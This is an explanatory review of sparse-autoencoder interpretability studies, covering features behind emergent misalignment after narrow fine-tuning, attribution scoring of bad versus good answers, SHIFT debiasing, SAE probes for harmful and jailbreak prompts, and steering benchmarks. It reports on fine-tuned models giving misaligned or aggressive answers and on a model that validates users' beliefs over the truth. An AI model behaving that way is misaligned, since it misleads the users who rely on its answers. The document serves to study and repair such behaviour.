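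The change in the toxic persona feature's activation also separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one. Activation rose substantially when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, although misalignment appeared in the researchers' evaluation only at 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. But the researchers had found the feature by studying models they already knew were misaligned. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, but someone would have had to recognise that these were the relevant ones.

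Repairing the model trained on insecure code did not require an SAE. Fine-tuning it on just 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1 per cent. The SAE therefore mainly helped to explain the misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues note that this was a fairly easy case, since they already knew about the misbehaviour, could grade it automatically, and were looking for the effects of a short, narrow period of training.

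OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examines features whose activation fell after fine-tuning, which a search for features that became more active would have missed. The feature whose activation fell most is strongly active at the marker that opens each assistant response. Turning it back up reduced misalignment to below 1 per cent in all the misaligned models, with less than 1 per cent of answers incoherent. Many of the features that could repair the misaligned models had only a limited ability to make the original model misaligned when turned down, so losing them may contribute to misalignment without being enough to cause it.

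### Scoring features by their effect on bad answers

Comparing two models requires a well-behaved version for comparison, and the features that changed most may not be the ones that matter. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, instead compare good and bad answers that one model gives to the same prompt. For each feature $i$ and each token $t$ of the prompt, they compute

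$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\left((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\right)$$

Here $d_i$ is the feature's direction, $a_t$ is the activation, and $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over many prompts. The gradient $g_t$ measures how the loss on the answer changes with the activation. The loss is lower when the answer is more probable. The formula is attribution patching with the average activation as the replacement value.

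Suppose the activation has a component of 3 along a feature's direction, compared with an average of 1. If the gradient along that direction is −0.2 for the bad answer, the feature scores 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If the gradient is 0.1 for the good answer, the feature scores −0.2. The difference, 0.6, means the feature favours the bad answer. The researchers average these differences over tokens and pairs of answers. Both answers follow the same prompt, so the activations at the prompt's tokens are identical, and the difference in scores there comes only from the gradients.

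One study tested attribution on a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of answers, and on a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't, using 148 pairs. For each model, the study compared the top 100 features by attribution with another 100 chosen by the difference in activation between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one, steering with every feature on both lists. The attribution list had more features that could increase or reduce the bad behaviour, and its average effect was larger.

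The same feature ranked first by attribution in both cases, and no feature on either list had a stronger effect. Turning it up increased misalignment by 53 per cent and undesirable validation by 40 per cent. Steering with it produced aggressive and inflammatory language, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. The texts that activated it most were political arguments, so a label based only on those texts would have described it as political.

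This is good evidence for selecting features by attribution, but it doesn't show that SAE features are better than other units, because both lists came from an SAE. The lists also differed in two ways, since one used a gradient score and compared two answers, while the other used activations and compared two models. The attribution formula uses only each feature's direction, not the SAE's encoder, so researchers could apply it to neurons or any other list of directions and steer with the best of those to see what the SAE added.

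### Removing a shortcut from a classifier

Marks and colleagues introduced SHIFT along with their feature circuits. In this method, a person decides which features a classifier should ignore. They trained a classifier on activations from Pythia-70M to distinguish professors from nurses. All the professors in the training biographies were male and all the nurses were female, so a classifier could separate them perfectly by detecting gender. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

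Their circuit for the classifier contained 67 features. The researchers read the texts that activated each feature, checked which tokens it affected, and judged 55 to be irrelevant to the person's profession. One example was a feature that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. They set these 55 features to zero and, in one version, trained the classifier further on the same biased data. The results, in per cent, were:

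| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen using labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features removed, chosen using labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Oracle, trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

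The last column gives each classifier's lowest accuracy among the four groups. The concept bottleneck is a classifier whose only inputs are a text's similarity to each concept on a list. For the two rows "chosen using labels", the researchers used the balanced data, which SHIFT doesn't use, to find and remove the units that contributed most to predicting gender. Human judgement did as well on overall accuracy and better on the worst group.

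Marks and colleagues could not try SHIFT itself with neurons, because they found almost none that a person could interpret. But these neurons were again coordinates along arbitrary axes, so MLP activations might have worked better. Removing the same number of neurons as features may also be an unfair comparison, since removing 55 neurons will not erase information spread over many.

Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies before training is simpler than SHIFT and does just as well on this task. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports that this gave an accuracy of 93.7 per cent overall and 89.2 per cent for the worst group, using an earlier layer of the model than Marks and colleagues did. At their layer, overall accuracy was 86.5 per cent. Most of SHIFT's benefit came from features for individual words. Removing only the ten features from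 the SAE on the token embeddings gave 72.3 per cent accuracy for the worst group, while removing only the other 45 gave 58.5 per cent.

Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought and is now less confident that SHIFT will work on harder ones. But he argues that SHIFT is meant for cases where no available data separates the wanted signal from the unwanted one. For example, a model might have learned to tell people what they already believe instead of what it thinks is true, and no list of words to delete would separate the two. Another commenter doubts that such cases will arise often, since a team willing to invest in interpretability could collect better data instead.

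SHIFT is therefore mainly evidence about changing a model's behaviour when a person uses feature labels to decide what to change. It is weaker evidence that SAEs find unexpected causes, because the researchers had built the gender shortcut into the data. SAEBench based its spurious correlation removal score on a similar task, and Chanin found that score unreliable.

### Detecting a concept that already has a name

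In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAE features help detect harmful requests. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 prompts. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, including jailbreaks absent from the training set. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat dangerous-sounding text in capital letters.

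The researchers expected a probe with only a few SAE features to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would have fewer chances to learn quirks of the training set. They found the opposite:

- An ordinary linear probe on the whole activation was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts.
- A probe with a single SAE feature could not even fit the training prompts.
- A probe with about 20 features did well on new prompts like those in training, but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones.
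- Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half of the gap with the ordinary probe.
- An ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the SAE had lost some of the relevant information.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni and colleagues, compares the two kinds of probe on many more datasets. On average, logistic regression on the original activations did better than probes on SAE features in every condition they tested. SAE probes did better on some individual datasets, so the researchers also tried adding them to a set of ordinary probes, but this gave no consistent improvement. According to Smith and colleagues, SAE probes had an advantage only when many training labels were wrong, or possibly when there was little data.

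In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the same researchers write that SAEs often looked promising at first, but the advantage disappeared when the team looked harder for a strong baseline. For example, a probe that pools SAE features over a whole text has an unfair advantage over one that sees only the last token. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that some positive results for SAE classifiers relied on last-token baselines, and that in the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, the SAE's advantage shrank when an ordinary probe could also use all the tokens.

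Marks objects that these experiments don't test whether an SAE has divided activations into the right concepts. Even a perfect SAE might not help a probe generalise, because that depends on whether classifiers generalise better when they use only a few concepts. He thinks a fairer test would let a person read the features and exclude the irrelevant ones, as in SHIFT. One of the DeepMind researchers replies that harmful intent is a concept people care about, so such a large gap still counts against SAEs, but would have accepted results slightly worse than an ordinary probe's.

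Another reader suggested that the model may have its own concept of harm, slightly different from the one behind the labels. An SAE could find the model's concept and still lose to a probe trained on the labels. The reader proposed instead predicting whether the model will refuse a request, which would be closer to explaining an output. Smith and colleagues label a request as harmful even if a jailbreak succeeds and the model complies, so a probe that detects every harmful request wouldn't explain why the model answered some of them. The results are strong evidence against using current SAEs to detect known concepts, but weak evidence about whether SAEs can find the causes of an output.

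### Finding faults in the data

SAEs were more useful to Smith and colleagues for checking their prompts. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then noticed that the harmful prompts were all instructions, while the harmless set included questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before training the final probes. The corrections also helped the ordinary probes, which might otherwise have learned the same shortcuts, so comparing the SAE probes with the ordinary ones slightly understates what the SAE contributed.

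But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults without an SAE. They ran an ordinary probe over a large body of text and read the passages it scored highest. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* concludes that simple methods could match SAEs at finding misleading correlations and identifying poor datasets. An SAE feature may still be more convenient, because it separates one pattern from the rest, while a probe's top passages may reflect several at once.

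Another alternative is to search the training data. Marks says semantic search, which finds texts by meaning, was a good baseline in an exercise where researchers audited a model for a hidden problem. He takes this as evidence that researchers need interpretability methods of any kind less often than he had thought. Smith and colleagues still expect SAEs to be useful for investigating puzzling failures. Other methods can also find unexpected causes, so the case for SAEs depends on whether they find these causes faster or find some that other methods miss. None of these studies measures this directly.

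### Changing what a model writes

A direct way to steer a model toward a property is to subtract the average activation without the property from the average activation with it, then add the difference to the model's activations as it writes. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a comparison from CLaS-Bench, a 2026 benchmark that tests whether steering can make a model give relevant answers in a chosen language. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, this method scored 84.5, and a version that used SAE features scored 42.3.

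The two methods used different layers, 20 for the simple direction and 25 for the SAE, and the researchers chose their settings differently. The simple procedure as a whole did better, but the result doesn't show that SAE features caused the entire gap of 42.2 points. The simple direction also requires examples of the target language. These are easy to collect, but the method would be harder to use for a property that nobody has identified yet.

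AxBench, a benchmark from 2025, covers a wider range of concepts, and Smith and colleagues cite it as a negative result for steering with SAEs. A language model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expresses the concept, follows the user's instruction and reads fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

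Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a feature gets no credit when the answer is full of its concept but doesn't address the question.

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used AxBench to test whether SAEs with more interpretable features are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. They ranked the SAEs by interpretability, using SAEBench's test of label accuracy, and compared this with their ranking on steering.

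The rank correlation between the clarity of an SAE's features and its performance at steering was 0.298. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the clearer features was also better for steering in about 65 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among SAEs with about 50 active features, and SAEs with 160 or more showed no reliable correlation.

The researchers then selected features by how much turning them up changed the model's confidence in its most likely next token. They compared this with selecting features by output score, the method of Arad and colleagues, which measures whether a feature promotes the tokens it appears to represent. The average steering scores, out of a maximum of 2, were:

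| Features used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The new method's scores are 41, 37 and 13 per cent higher than those from selection by output score. The paper reports an improvement of 52.52 per cent, a figure that comes from subtracting one percentage gain over the unselected features from another. The researchers also tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which favours high scores. Even so, both selection methods clearly improved on no selection, so averaging over all features underestimates what an SAE's best features can do.

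After selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. An SAE's interpretability is therefore not a reliable guide to how well it steers. But the study gives each SAE one interpretability score, so it doesn't show whether clear features steer better than unclear ones within the same SAE. Wang, Hu and colleagues still expect feature labels to be useful for other work, such as filtering training data.

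In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap when they asked AI agents to choose individual features. For each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text, an agent wrote its own test passages and picked one of 131,072 features in a Gemma 2 9B SAE. The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 for picking features that were active on the concept but not on similar texts, close to the 98.9 for features chosen by experts. For steering, the best agent scored 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the experts' features.

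The agents' tool for examining the SAE reported only activations, so they couldn't use it to test a feature's effect before submitting it. Some of the experts' features came from a public list of features for steering, which gave the experts an advantage. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence about the agents' ability, but it supports Arad and colleagues' advice to choose steering features by their effects.
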